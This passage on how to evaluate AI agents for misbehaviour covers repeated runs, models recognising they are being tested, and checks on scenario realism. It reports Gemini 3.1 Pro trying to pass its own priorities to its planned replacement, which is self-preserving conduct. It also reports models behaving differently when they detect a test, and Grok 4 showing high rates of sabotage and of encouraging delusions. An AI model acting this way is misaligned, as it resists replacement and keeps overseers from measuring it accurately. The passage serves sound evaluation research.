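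Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios produced the behaviour in nearly every run and others in hardly any, but results varied a lot between runs for scenarios with middling average scores. An evaluator with a limited budget can run every scenario once or twice, then do extra runs of those with mixed results and those where even one failure would be serious.

### When a model recognises the test

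All these calculations describe how a model behaves in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real work. Zhang and colleagues tried to keep agents from recognising the test by letting them discover the threat and the opportunity through ordinary tools, without the urgent deadlines of earlier scenarios. This did not always work. In one published transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that its planned replacement might be a test, then tried to pass its own priorities on to its successor anyway.

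The AM-Bench scenarios vary in industry and threat, but they all share other features. In each one, an agent with a name in capital letters has two or three simple tasks, and while doing them it happens to find both a threat to itself and a way to respond. When it finishes, it receives a message that the task list is closed and gets one more chance to act. The published instructions for the office assistant also state that it is not in a test, which real employers rarely need to say. A model that has learned to notice such signs could recognise all 35 scenarios as tests, along with any others built from the same template.

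Some models recognise that they are being tested more often than others, so recognition can distort rankings of models as well as their measured rates of misbehaviour. In Bloom's tests of 16 models, only the output of Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly mentioned that they might be in a test. The three Claude models also had rates at or near zero for encouraging delusions and for sabotage. They may behave just as well when they do not recognise a test, or recognition may account for part of their good results. Grok 4's rates were between 43% and 70% on all four behaviours, so recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour. Some models may misbehave more because they treat the scenario as a game.

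When Gupta and colleagues removed transcripts in which Sonnet 4.5 seemed aware that it was being tested, or in which the scenario was unrealistic or invalid, the rate at which the model favoured its own work rose slightly. This suggests that the unfiltered rate was a little too low. However, the remaining transcripts may come from different kinds of scenario from those removed, and a filter can only catch suspicions that the model puts into words.

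A better check makes realism one of the crossed factors. The evaluator keeps the threat, the opportunity and the correct behaviour the same, but writes one version with a tidy plot and another with the irrelevant messages and loose ends of a real workplace. People who do the work can judge which version is more believable. If an agent's failure rate differs between the two, the rate from the tidy version is a poor guide to how the agent behaves in a real workplace. Even if the rates match, the evaluator should compare the results with records of what the agent does in use.
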